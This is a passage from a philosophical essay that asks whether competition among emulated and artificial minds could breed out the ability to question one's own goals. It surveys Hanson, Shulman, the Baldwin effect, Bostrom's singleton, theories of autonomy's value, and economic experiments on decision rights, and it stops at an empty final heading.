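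Another economist, Bryan Caplan, reviewed the book for Econlib (2016) and objected that selection would go much further than Hanson allows. He thinks ems would mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics content to serve their employers. In the comments, a reader suggested keeping an em's intellect and suppressing its self-awareness. Hanson replied that we know of no "self-awareness" part of the brain that we could cut out without harming the rest. The reader doubted that anyone could emulate whole brains without first understanding them far better than we do now.

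A similar dispute could arise about the ability to revise one's goals, though that ability is not the same as self-awareness. Hanson's reply is a stronger objection to the idea of deliberately removing the ability than to the idea of losing it through selection. Selection can change a trait without anyone understanding the mechanism behind it, as when dog breeders produced docile dogs long before anyone knew what a gene was.

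In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) explains how selection among emulations could be much faster than dog breeding. A trainer could educate thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Most people would object to being deleted, so this method favours what Shulman calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. A superorganism could also save a worker's mind at its freshest, run a new copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

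The same method produces workers whose motives other members can trust. The group tests a saved mind thoroughly for loyalty and then copies it as often as it likes. Experience might gradually change the copies' values, so the members agree to deletion before this can happen. This protects the group against corruption, but the group would also delete a copy that had discovered something wrong with its aims.

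Superorganisms might also have a military advantage. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would then lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. People who care about their own survival would each face a 90 per cent chance of death if their side struck first. A superorganism would regard the same losses as ordinary deletions and soon replace the missing members.

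A member of a superorganism could be reflective. Some people have already concluded, after much thought, that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, and that a sufficiently similar copy provides it. Others would die for a cause. Either kind of person might freely agree to become the template for a superorganism. But billions of later copies would act on a decision that none of them had time to reconsider.

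### When learning turns into instinct

Evolutionary biology offers a partial parallel. Plasticity is an organism's ability to adapt during its lifetime, for example by learning. Turney's *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* lists ten trade-offs between plasticity and rigidity. An animal that learns to avoid snakes by trial and error may die from its first mistake. Learning also uses energy, leaves the animal vulnerable until it has finished, and fails if the right experience never comes along. In a stable environment, an instinct can produce the same behaviour more reliably and with less energy and risk, so selection tends to replace learning with instinct.

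This replacement is one part of what biologists call the Baldwin effect. The other part is that learning can help a population evolve the behaviour in the first place. Offspring inherit the ability to learn the behaviour, but not what their parents learned. Those born with more of the behaviour already in place have less to learn.

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated the effect with a simple simulation. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and one gene controls each connection. A gene has three forms: 1 sets the connection correctly, 0 sets it incorrectly, and ? leaves it to a switch the organism sets by learning. The network is useless unless all 20 connections are right, so an organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none.

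Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the settings. There are 1,000 organisms, and at the start each gene has a 25 per cent chance of being 1, a 25 per cent chance of being 0, and a 50 per cent chance of being ?. An organism has up to 1,000 trials. On each trial it sets all its switches at random, and it stops as soon as the whole network is right. If this happens on trial *i*, its fitness is

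*F* = 1 + 19 × (1000 − *i*) / 1000.

An organism born with the right network has a fitness of 20, and one that never finds it has a fitness of 1. Fitter organisms are more likely to become parents, and each offspring combines genes from two parents.

Only about three of the first thousand organisms have no incorrect gene, and only these can succeed. But when one succeeds early, its genes spread quickly. According to Houghton's (2024) summary in *Cooperation as well as learning*, the incorrect form has disappeared by about the twentieth generation, and about 45 per cent of the remaining genes are ? and 55 per cent are 1. Hinton and Nowlan's simulated evolution never solved the problem without the ? form.

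So a good deal of plasticity survived. Hinton and Nowlan explain that an organism can learn its last few switch settings in a handful of trials, so there is little pressure to make them innate. Harvey calculates that an organism with five ? genes and no incorrect ones has an expected fitness of 19.4, out of a maximum of 20. When he reran the simulation 20 times, for 500 generations each, between 6 and 20 per cent of the genes were still ? at the end. With so little selection, chance alone could spread the ? form of a gene through the whole population.

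Fontanari and Santos (*The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, 2017) object that the original experiment showed only that selection favours learning. To find out whether instinct completely replaces learning, they ran the simulation until every organism was genetically identical. All 20 genes ended up in the correct form in about 17 per cent of runs, after some 2,000 generations on average. They estimate that without learning this would happen in about one run in 10 million. Learning therefore made complete hard-wiring far more likely, though most runs still did not produce it. Hard-wiring was also less likely when learning was very easy, which suggests that competition might not remove reflection if reflection were easy enough.

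However, the organisms in the simulation learn only the means to a fixed goal, which they cannot question. There is one right network throughout, and Hinton and Nowlan note that an organism must be able to recognize it when it finds it, so the goal is in place before learning begins. The experiment shows how a fixed answer can replace a flexible search while the right answer stays the same. A similar process could fix an agent's final goal only if agents with that goal kept winning for a very long time.

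### Why flexible minds might win

The same goal might not keep winning, because conditions change. Turney agrees with Hinton and Nowlan that unpredictable environments favour learning, since evolution is too slow to keep up with them. Assadi similarly argues that technology now changes so quickly that no set of institutional practices has time to spread everywhere before the next change makes it obsolete. But he adds that if technological progress slows or stops, selection will have time to act again.

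A changing environment favours flexibility about means, which the cataloguer already has plenty of. It would protect self-governance only if it also favoured agents that can change their ends. Turney's paper suggests why it might. Animals cannot aim directly at evolutionary fitness, because it is too hard to tell which actions promote it, so they pursue simpler goals, such as eating sweet and fatty food. These goals promote fitness only in some environments. When the environment changes, an agent that can drop an outdated goal may do better than one that cannot.

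This gives self-governance only limited protection. Selection would favour goal changes that helped an agent spread, whether or not the new goals were more worth having. An agent much more intelligent than any animal might also be able to aim directly at its own spread, and then it would never need another goal. Assadi describes a long race to colonize space that ends with the universe controlled by agents whose main goal is to copy themselves and claim more of it.

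A better argument, close to Müller and Cannon's, is that an agent able to reason at all may also be able to question its goals. An agent that can ask whether a telescope is worth its cost already has much of what it needs to ask whether a catalogue is, and a mind that could not ask the second question might be worse at the first. In his Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that artificial minds will keep their values in a separate module that holds them stable. He points out that people, firms and nations often change their values, as does software.

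The argument is strongest for emulations, which copy the whole human brain, and weaker for minds that engineers build from scratch. In Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, researchers have already learned to separate the parts of a mind. Even in emulations, the capacity for self-governance survives as a by-product only while removing it takes more resources than keeping it. A trainer with a million disposable copies could keep looking for a way to remove it with fewer resources.

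### What could stop the competition

Assadi names three conditions, any of which might prevent an evolutionary future. One is a world government, which could ban advantageous but unwanted practices, such as making workers that cannot question their work. Another is strong coordination without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey avoided overfishing by limiting the number of licences, drawing lots for numbered fishing spots, and moving along one spot each day. They did all the monitoring and enforcement themselves.

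The last condition is a strong and lasting advantage of defence over attack, which would let a community ignore its rivals. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands had this kind of protection until farming peoples learned to cross oceans. A community of reflective agents in a distant galaxy might be similarly safe if it could survive the competition for tens of billions of years, until the expansion of the universe cuts groups of galaxies off from one another.

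Assadi assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions fail. Its probability is then at least the probability that they all fail. If *E* is an evolutionary future, *W* a world government, *C* strong coordination and *D* a strong defensive advantage, then

P(*E*) ≥ P(no *W*) × P(no *C*, given no *W*) × P(no *D*, given no *W* and no *C*).

Assadi gives no figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that no world government forms, a 70 per cent chance that strong coordination then fails too, and an 80 per cent chance that defence has no lasting advantage if both are absent. The lower bound is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34 per cent. These figures are conditional on humanity not going extinct, or losing control to its own machines, before competition removes the capacity for self-governance. If the chance of such an event is 20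 per cent, the bound falls to about 27 per cent.

Assadi concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future requires being very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. But moderate confidence in each condition is enough to make the lower bound on the probability of such a future small. If each is a little under two-thirds likely, given that the earlier ones fail, the bound is about 5 per cent. The true probability could still be much higher, because a world government might exist without using its powers, or might rule for a million years and then break up.

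The probability that competition removes self-governance differs from the probability of an evolutionary future, and the formula gives no lower bound for it. An evolutionary future is one that almost nobody would have chosen, but its inhabitants could still govern themselves if flexible minds turn out to compete best.

### The singleton

Bostrom considers two ways to protect the kinds of mind he values. One is to stop their competitors from ever arising. He thinks this is hopeless, because some people alive today would happily upload, copy themselves and outsource whatever they could, and because growth and learning can change anyone's character. Only a completely static society could keep such competitors from arising, and he doesn't want one.

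The other remedy is to change what competition rewards, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that keep their abilities. Taxes and subsidies could also fund time to reflect. Bostrom doubts that a free market would support such minds unaided, because even if a million people want them to exist in the far future, each person's contribution makes a negligible difference, so everyone is tempted to leave the cost to others. A single country could impose the tax, but it would fall behind rivals that did not.

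Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that people everywhere share and enforce. It has no external competitors, so it can adopt policies that make it less productive and still survive.

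He admits that a singleton might also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Shulman explains that such a regime could keep control by copying one loyal mind until there was a police officer for every other resident, and by replacing each officer with a fresh copy before its loyalty changed. Assadi quotes Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state would have no outside world to compare itself with and could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Hanson thinks central powers able to limit competition are a greater danger than competition itself, because he expects values to converge much faster under them. A ruler's choice, rather than selection, could then produce lock-in, a state in which values or institutions are fixed for a very long time and nobody can change them from within.

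Even a benevolent singleton might have to give up some of what it was meant to protect. Bostrom suggests that it could enforce its laws across space by building a fundamental desire to obey them into every colonizer, and requiring colonizers to build the same desire into their descendants. Shulman suggests that rival powers could enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors, and that regularly resetting the inspectors to saved states would stop them from carrying away secrets. Both proposals keep competition in check by using agents that cannot lastingly change their minds. If the laws or the treaty turned out to be a mistake, these agents would have difficulty acting on that discovery.

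## Is governing oneself good in itself, or only for what it brings?

Protecting self-governance from competition would use resources that could otherwise support more happy agents. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on whether self-governance has intrinsic value, meaning value apart from what it brings about.

One way to find out is to compare two lives that differ only in self-governance. Imagine two star-cataloguers that live equally long, enjoy their work equally and produce equally useful catalogues. The reflective cataloguer once asked whether cataloguing was worth a whole life and decided that it was, but would have stopped if it had decided otherwise. The fixed cataloguer could never have asked. If self-governance is good only for what it brings, neither life is better, so if the reflective cataloguer does have the better life, self-governance is good in itself.

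This comparison is hard to make because people who can't reconsider their goals tend to run into trouble, and someone who tries to imagine that all goes well may still half expect it. Even if the reflective cataloguer's life is better, the difference might be worth no more than an extra afternoon at the telescope.

### What self-governance might add to a life

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of governing oneself in *On Liberty* (1859), where he called it "individuality". He wrote that a person who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only an ape's power of imitation, while one who chooses for himself uses all his faculties. Mill granted that someone might stay on a good path without choosing it, but asked what that person would be worth as a human being. He also imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, grow corn and even say prayers. He thought that replacing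 the men and women of his day with them would be a considerable loss, imperfect as those people were. But the automatons presumably feel nothing, so part of what is lost may be feeling.

Although Mill was a utilitarian, Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, reads him as holding that autonomy is part of happiness rather than only a means to it. If so, taking away a person's self-governance would also change her happiness, so a comparison of lives with and without self-governance has to hold contentment equal instead of happiness.

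Thomas Hurka's "Why Value Autonomy?" (1987) appeals to an ideal of agency, that of making a difference to the world and determining facts about it. Gustafsson's *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (2020) quotes Hurka's main illustration. Someone who picks the best of ten options is also responsible for rejecting the other nine, unlike someone who had only the best option. The fixed cataloguer does quite well by this standard, since it turns down many telescopes and surveys. But it is not responsible for what may be the most important fact about its life, that it spends it on stars and not on music, because it never turned music down.

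In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz described the autonomous person as part-author of his life. Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, contrasts this with being merely the passive protagonist, and stresses "part" because circumstances beyond our control shape everyone's story. For Raz, choice is valuable when the options are worth having and different kinds of value favour different options, so that a reasonable person could go either way. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, quotes a related idea from Robert Nozick, who thought that objective rankings of value leave gaps, and that individuality lies in the particular pattern of life that someone chooses and lives within those gaps. The fixed cataloguer lives such a pattern but did not choose it.

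L. W. Sumner treats autonomy as a condition that happiness must meet to count as well-being, rather than as a further good alongside happiness. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, quotes his view that well-being is "authentic happiness", the happiness of an informed and autonomous subject. This view helps in assessing the well-being of people who have adapted to bad circumstances. A servant who grew up expecting nothing better may sincerely report that she is satisfied, but if her upbringing fixed the standard she judges by, her report is poor evidence of how well her life is going. The same doubt applies to a cataloguer whose makers fixed its standards. If Sumner is right, a contented agent might have much less well-being than it appears to.

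### The worth of agents

Mill, Hurka, Raz and Sumner are concerned with what makes a life go well, while the Kantian argument is about what agents are worth. Kant held that rational beings have dignity, a worth that has no equivalent, because they can give themselves the moral law. On this view a miserable person has as much dignity as a happy one.

Darwall thinks this dignity includes the authority to demand that others let us make our own choices. Parents may decide what a small child eats, guided only by her welfare. But if they keep urging their middle-aged daughter to eat her broccoli over her protests, they fail to respect her authority to decide, even if eating it would do her good.

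Darwall distinguishes the idea that people have a claim to autonomy from the idea that autonomy is a good outcome. Suppose Bob is about to interfere with Carol's choices, and you could shock him into leaving her alone by interfering with Ann's in exactly the same way. If autonomy is only a good outcome, it makes no difference which interference happens. If people have a claim to it, you have a reason not to interfere with Ann, even though Bob will then interfere with Carol.

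So the Kantian argument implies that it is wrong to take self-governance away from someone who has it. It doesn't obviously imply that anything is wrong with a future in which nobody has self-governance and nobody took it from anyone, since no one's claim would have been ignored. Kant went further in the *Critique of Judgment*, where he wrote that without human beings the whole of creation would be a mere desert, with no final purpose. But that is an additional premise about what makes a world valuable, and it doesn't follow from the duty to respect the agents who exist.

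### The experience machine

Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the most famous argument that happiness isn't all that matters. The machine stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose your experiences two years at a time, coming out briefly to choose the next set. While you are inside, you believe it is all really happening. Nozick thought we would have good reason not to plug in, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

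He offered three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is not brave, kind or anything else in particular. And the machine confines us to a reality that people have made. None of these reasons counts against the fixed cataloguer's life. It really does map the stars, it has a definite character, and people did not make the sky it looks at.

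The machine therefore tests contact with reality at least as much as self-governance, and a person could have either without the other. Someone might examine her goals carefully, conclude that pleasure matters most, and plug in for that reason, reviewing the decision every two years. She would govern herself, at least at those intervals, while living in a world that isn't real. The fixed cataloguer is in contact with reality all day but never governs itself. People may refuse to enter the machine only because they don't want to be deceived about where they are.

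### The personal despot

A better test keeps a person in the real world and changes only who runs her life. James Griffin wrote that even if he were convinced that a "personal despot" would give him more desirable experiences than he could get for himself, he would want to go on being his own master. Pugh builds an argument on this reaction. If autonomy were good only as a means to happiness, we would have every reason to hand our lives to a wise and benevolent despot who could make us happier. Many of us would refuse even if we believed the despot could do it, which suggests that we value autonomy for its own sake.

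Pugh thinks a life under the despot would still have some worth, because its pleasures would be good for the person who had them. But he argues that other goods contribute more to a life when a person achieves them by pursuing her own goals, because the life is then meaningfully hers.

Hedonists, who think that only pleasure is good in itself, deny all this. As Darwall explains, a follower of Jeremy Bentham can agree that people often know best what will please them and that making choices can be enjoyable, but will hold that the pleasure is no more valuable for having come from autonomy. The hedonist can also explain why we would reject the despot. People who offer to run others' lives for their own good have so often been mistaken or dishonest that distrusting them is a sensible habit, and the habit persists even when we are told to assume that this despot is perfect. People can also come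 to love a means for its own sake, as a miser comes to love money.

This explanation weakens the despot argument, but it doesn't establish hedonism. A similar explanation could account for why we value pleasure, which presumably evolved because it guided our ancestors towards food and mates. If such origins discredit the value we place on autonomy, they may also discredit the value we place on pleasure.

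A more serious problem is that the despot is another person, and we may object to having a master more than to losing control of our lives. We can separate the two by replacing the despot with an inherited quirk of the brain that fixes one of a person's goals for life. It is much less obvious that anyone would object to that. Many parents couldn't stop loving their children, and few of them regard this as a misfortune, which suggests that an unalterable goal need not make a life worse. But a parent can think about that love and see that it is worth having, while the fixed cataloguer can't do the same with its love of stars. If the cataloguer's life lacks something, it may be the ability to judge its goal more than the ability to change it.

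### A disaster of one's own making

The philosopher Jukka Varelius doubts that a reasonable person would always want to keep governing herself. He imagines a woman who very much wants a good marriage and a satisfying job but has found neither. She knows of studies showing that people are more satisfied with partners and jobs that experts choose for them. She would plausibly welcome the experts' help. Suppose instead that she refuses it. She marries and divorces twice, her work becomes tedious, and she starts to drink. When a friend asks whether she can find anything of value in her life, she says she is proud that she brought about this disaster herself. Varelius thinks anyone would have to take this answer as a bitter joke.

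Someone might object that her losses are so large that they hide the value of her autonomy. Varelius therefore adds a second woman, who is already happy with her fiancé and her career, and whom the experts could make only slightly happier. She might well refuse their help, but he thinks this would be because she loves her fiancé and doubts that the experts could do better in her case. He also says that people can accept help without losing their autonomy, since they can decide freely to accept it and can usually withdraw their consent later.

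The ruined life is good evidence that autonomy isn't worth every sacrifice of happiness. It is weaker evidence that autonomy has no intrinsic value, because a real good can still be too small to make up for misery. A fairer test would compare a life the woman ruins herself with one the experts ruin just as badly. Varelius thinks autonomy wouldn't help even here, because bad choices are worse for us the more they are our own, as when someone autonomously commits what she considers a terrible crime.

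Varelius may be right about ruined lives without being right about contented ones. Let *h* be the value of everything in a life apart from self-governance, and let *s* be 1 if the agent governs itself and 0 if it does not. Self-governance might add a fixed bonus to the value of the life, *W*, or it might magnify whatever is already there. With invented numbers, the two possibilities are

*W* = *h* + 2*s*

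*W* = *h* × (1 + 0.2*s*).

If a ruined life has *h* = −10, the fixed bonus raises its value to −8 when the person ruined it herself, the consolation Varelius finds absurd. The multiplier lowers it to −12, as he would expect. But for a good life with *h* = 10, both formulas give 12. His example therefore counts against a fixed bonus but leaves open whether contented agents would have better lives if they also governed themselves. Pugh's idea that autonomy amplifies other goods resembles the multiplier, although he denies that a man who enjoys hurting people is worse off for doing it autonomously.

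### Outsourcing one's life

Mikhail Valdman's "Outsourcing Self-Government" (2010) gives a different reason to doubt the despot argument. Valdman thinks it confuses the value of making our own decisions with the value of having our decisions reflect our deepest goals and values. A despot might change your values to make you happier. Valdman instead imagines a committee of experts who leave your values alone but are better than you at working out how to live by them. They step in only when your own reasoning goes wrong. We already trust financial advisers in a similar way. Valdman concludes that we should prefer the committee, and that making decisions for ourselves has no value of its own.

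Pugh replies that some goals include doing the thing oneself. A pianist who only wanted to hit the right notes of Rachmaninov's second concerto might be happy to download the skill, but if she wants to play her own interpretation, no committee can do that for her. He also distinguishes autonomy in a single decision from autonomy over a life, which means living by one's own freely chosen long-term commitments. Valdman's committee overrules single decisions to protect those commitments, so on Pugh's view the example shows only that it can be sensible to give up the lesser kind of autonomy for the greater.

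Enoch also disagrees with Valdman. He separates "non-alienation", which is living in accordance with one's deep commitments, from "sovereignty", which is having the final word. Suppose Enoch is committed to a diet and is about to give in and eat a dessert when his son takes it away. Enoch then lives more in line with his commitments, but he doesn't have the final word on whether he eats the dessert. He thinks both non-alienation and sovereignty are valuable, and that full autonomy also requires the right connection between them.

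The fixed cataloguer does very well on these measures. It lives by its deepest commitment, it has the final say over how it spends its days, and its life fits its commitment because of its own decisions. It would also be an ideal client for Valdman's committee, since it would never change its mind about what it wants. The only requirement it clearly fails is Pugh's, that a person choose her commitments freely. Valdman and his critics mostly disagree about who should carry out a set of values, but self-governance also depends on who judges those values.

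Valdman's example can be extended to cover this. A second committee could examine your values for you and quietly replace any that you would have rejected on reflection with the ones you would have adopted. You would never reflect on them yourself. The comparison with financial advisers no longer applies, because this committee chooses the client's goals instead of working towards them. Many people who would hire the first committee would probably hesitate over the second, even though reflection would lead them to the same values. That hesitation seems better evidence that self-governance is good in itself than a refusal to obey a despot. But it is only an intuition, and dislike of other people's interference may explain part of it.

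### Gustafsson's paradox

Gustafsson argues that freedom of choice cannot be intrinsically valuable, because the idea leads to a contradiction. He represents a situation by the set of options open to a person, and calls one set's freedom of choice "intrinsically better" than another's if it has more value for its own sake. If freedom of choice has such value, he argues, it should meet five conditions:

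1. **Rational diversity.** If a rational person could prefer either of two options, having both offers better freedom of choice than having only one of them.
2. **Dominated options.** Adding options that every rational person must like less than something already available does not make the freedom of choice better.
3. **Harmless expansion.** Adding options never makes it worse.
4. **No-choice parity.** A person with a single option has no freedom of choice, so no single-option set offers better freedom of choice than any other.
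5. **Transitivity.** If one set offers at least as good freedom of choice as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first offers at least as good as the third.

Each condition looks reasonable, but they conflict in an example that Gustafsson takes from the economist Robert Sugden. A dentist can perform an operation that is painful but has no side effects (*p*), one that is painless but has side effects (*e*), or one that has neither drawback (*n*). Rational people may disagree about *p* and *e*, but everyone must prefer *n*. Let *V* stand for the intrinsic value of the freedom of choice that a set offers. Then:

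- *V*{*p*, *e*} > *V*{*p*}, by rational diversity.
- *V*{*p*, *e*, *n*} ≥ *V*{*p*, *e*}, by harmless expansion.
- *V*{*n*} = *V*{*p*, *e*, *n*}, because adding *p* and *e* to *n* makes the freedom of choice neither better (dominated options) nor worse (harmless expansion).
- *V*{*n*} > *V*{*p*}, from the three lines above, by transitivity.

But the last line contradicts no-choice parity, since a patient who must have the perfect operation has no more choice than one who must have the painful one. Gustafsson gives up rational diversity, because it is the only condition that implies that some sets offer better freedom of choice than others. He concludes that freedom of choice is valuable only for what it leads to.

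Hurka would reject the condition on dominated options because, on his view, each inferior option gives a person one more thing to turn down. Gustafsson answers with the example of an employee whose boss allows her to take a pay cut of any size. She can now turn down many lower salaries, but it is hard to believe that this makes her life better.

Sugden and Peter Jones, who proved a similar theorem, suggest that the conditions seem plausible together only because we switch between two ideas. Freedom of choice might be valuable because it caters to many different preferences, or because it requires people to make significant decisions. On the second idea, adding *n* turns a hard decision into a trivial one, so harmless expansion fails. Gustafsson replies that *n* might be only slightly better than whichever of the others a patient prefers. If adding it also caused a large loss of valuable freedom,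 its small advantage could not outweigh that loss, and offering patients the extra operation would be worse overall. That conclusion seems wrong, so his reply is convincing for choices between operations.

The paradox does not directly concern the ability to revise one's goals. A prisoner with a single option can still rethink what she wants from life, but the fixed cataloguer can't, even if it has a million options. Gustafsson allows that "freedom" can cover more than freedom of choice. Amartya Sen, for instance, writes of the freedom to lead the life we would choose.

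But the paradox returns if the value of self-governance depends on the range of goals an agent could adopt. Let *p* be a life of astronomy, *e* a life of music, and *n* some goal plainly better than either. The same steps imply that an agent stuck with *n* has a better range of goals than one stuck with *p*, even though neither can adopt any other goal. Defenders of self-governance should therefore not describe it as access to a longer list of goals.

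They would do better to say that the value is in judging. An agent that holds *n* because it has seen that *n* is best has done something that an agent born with *n* has not. So the condition on dominated options is doubtful for goals. The reflective agent must have been able to adopt *p* or *e* if it had judged differently, but only because its judgement had to be able to make a difference, not because the worse goals were worth having. The employee gains nothing by turning down lower salaries, but someone who has felt the pull of a cruel cause, understood what is wrong with it and turned it down seems to have achieved something.

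### Beings that never had the capacity

Most of these arguments appeal to people who already govern their lives and want to continue. The fixed cataloguer has never governed its life and doesn't want to. Pugh points out that if well-being consists in getting what one actually desires, autonomy is part of a good life only for those who want it. On that view, the cataloguer lacks nothing. On objective-list theories, some things are good for us whether or not we want them, so the cataloguer's life could still lack something good.

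Raz's case for autonomy doesn't transfer easily to such beings, because he tied it to a certain kind of society. He argued that where people are expected to choose their own work and spouses, they can prosper only if they are autonomous. That gives no reason to think autonomy would benefit an agent in a society of cataloguers. Sumner's autonomy condition also needs a limit, because otherwise a happy dog would have no well-being. The natural limit is to apply it only to beings that can be autonomous. This would exempt the fixed cataloguer, but perhaps not an agent whose capacity for autonomy someone had suppressed.

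In *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals*, Wilcox (2021) argues that agents without autonomy can still have some of what makes autonomy valuable. He imagines Florence, a horse whose devoted ranger satisfies all her desires on a strict schedule. She never decides when to eat, where to run or which horses to spend time with. Wilcox thinks this harms her even if she feels no worse for it, because making such choices is a way of determining the course of one's life. He compares autonomous people to architects who also build, and animals to builders who lay one brick after another without a plan but still construct something of their own.

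The fixed cataloguer is a builder, since it chooses its instruments, its methods and the order of its work. A future full of such agents would therefore keep much of what Wilcox values. The ranger's horse is a better model for a specialized subsystem that makes no choices of its own. The cataloguer does lack the architect's part, but it isn't clear that this makes it unfortunate. A horse can't compose music, and we don't think it unfortunate for that reason.

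Mill's objection to exchanging people for automatons still holds, because it compares different possible inhabitants of the world and does not require that any of them be unfortunate. If judging one's own goals makes a life better, then a world of reflective cataloguers would be better than an equally happy world of cataloguers with fixed goals, even though the fixed ones would have nothing to complain about.

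## What do experiments show about how people value deciding for themselves?

The arguments about despots and committees depend on what people would choose in situations they will never face. Economists have looked for similar preferences with real money, by letting people pay to keep control of something another person could handle for them. But someone may pay because she overrates her own ability, or because relying on a stranger feels riskier, so economists have to rule out both explanations before they can conclude that she values control itself.

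### Betting on oneself

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) describes an experiment with 108 participants, most of them students at the University of Delaware. In the main version, each participant looked at a series of logic questions for 15 seconds each. She estimated her chance of answering each of her own questions correctly, and an anonymous partner's chance of answering each of his. She then chose ten times between two bets. One paid $20 if she later got a particular question right, and the other paid $20 if her partner got a different question right. While choosing, she saw her earlier estimates but not the questions.

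Participants' estimates make it possible to distinguish a taste for control from overconfidence. A participant who overrates herself should still take the bet she thinks is more likely to pay. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because both bets pay $20 or nothing. If she gives herself a 50 per cent chance and her partner 55 per cent, but still bets on herself, she gives up $1 in expected winnings by her own estimate.

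Participants with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have bet on themselves half the time. Given participants' actual beliefs, maximizing their expected earnings would have meant doing so in 56.3 per cent of choices, but they did so in 59.9 per cent. Overconfidence therefore explains about two-thirds of the excess over half, and a preference for control explains the rest. In the published version (2014), the gap between actual choices and those that would maximize expected earnings is wider, at 64.9 per cent against 56.4. In both versions, the average participant would sacrifice between 8 and 15 per cent of her expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

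People varied a lot around the average. Owens and colleagues could work out a consistent personal price for control for 69 people. By their more cautious method, 45 of them would pay nothing for control, 18 would pay something, and six would pay to avoid it.

Participants also knew less about their partners than about themselves, and people often avoid bets with unclear odds. To test whether this affected their choices, the experimenters gave one group a lot of information about their partners, including their scores on an earlier quiz. In that group, the overall gap between actual and predicted choices shrank to 0.4 percentage points, but the average price per person did not fall. Owens and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to a few people who repeatedly bet on their partners. They may be right, but the group had only 26 members.

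The experiment also doesn't quite test how people value deciding for themselves, because the participant chose the bet in either case. She paid to have the result depend on her own performance.

### Keeping the decision

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tested more directly how people value the right to decide, using Swiss participants. One player could keep the right to run a risky project or hand it to a delegate. Whoever ran the project chose a number from 0 to 100 as their effort level. That number was the project's percentage chance of success, and higher numbers cost more. Skill played no part, so players could not be overconfident about their own.

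The player also stated the minimum effort the delegate would have to make for her to hand over the decision. At that level, she should be indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up. The experimenters then turned her answers into two lotteries, without telling her where the lotteries came from, and asked what guaranteed payment she would accept in place of each. If the right to decide is worth nothing in itself, she should value the two lotteries equally.

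Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, work through an example. A player picks an effort of 50 for herself and would accept 40 from the delegate. Keeping control then gives her an even chance of 195 points or 75. Delegating at her minimum gives her a 40 per cent chance of 190 points and a 60 per cent chance of 100. Suppose she would swap the first lottery for 140 sure points and the second for 160. Then

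value of the decision right = 160 − 140 = 20 points.

The player refused to delegate until doing so made her 20 points better off. A cautious player would value risky lotteries less, but her caution would already have shaped the minimum she set, so caution alone should not produce a gap.

Ferreira and colleagues repeated the experiment in France and Japan, with 274 people in the deciding role. The average value of the right to decide ranged from 19 to 42 points across groups, compared with 27 in the Swiss data. About 89 per cent of players put a positive value on it.

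For some players, they also replaced the human delegate with a simple computer program that always chose the project that suited the delegate's side and set its effort at random. If people keep decisions because they resent interference from others, or enjoy power over them, the premium should have disappeared when no other person was involved. It was still about 37 points in France and 41 in Japan. This is some evidence that dislike of having a master does not explain the whole reaction to Griffin's personal despot. But Ferreira and colleagues note that Neri and Rommeswinkel, using a different design, found that dislike of interference mattered and freedom to choose did not.

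### Paying to choose between equals

In the cleanest and most recent of these experiments, *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) first found two lotteries that a participant liked equally. One was fixed, with a 75 per cent chance of 1,600 points and a 25 per cent chance of 600. The other offered an even chance of 600 points or a larger prize, which the experimenters adjusted over ten choices until the participant seemed indifferent between the lotteries. They then asked how much she would pay to choose between the two herself instead of letting another participant choose.

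Let *U* be the value to her of either lottery, *p* the price of choosing, and *d* whatever value she places on choosing as such. She should choose for herself whenever

*U* + *d* − *p* > *U*,

that is, whenever *d* is greater than *p*. The value of the lotteries cancels out, so the highest price she will accept measures *d*.

Among 1,422 people online, participants would pay an average of 5 per cent of the lottery's value to choose for themselves. About 54 per cent would pay to choose, 19 per cent would pay nothing either way, and 27 per cent would pay to have someone else choose. The participants who kept the choice then split almost evenly between the two lotteries, which suggests they were indifferent between them.

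However, the average price of 67 points was worth less than seven pence, and the median was only 12 points. When the alternative was a coin toss rather than a human delegate, the average price fell by half, although 47 per cent of people would still pay something. So the identity of the delegate seems to matter more here than it did in France and Japan. Freundt and colleagues also concede that they can't tell whether people liked choosing or disliked leaving things to chance. And the price people would pay was unrelated to their scores on standard psychological questionnaires about autonomy and control, so it may not measure the same thing.

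People's use of forecasting algorithms hints that a small amount of control may be enough to satisfy them. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites work from 2016 in which people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could slightly adjust the result. Overconfidence could explain some of this reluctance, and people may now delegate to AI differently from how they used algorithms in 2016.

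### Surveys on the experience machine

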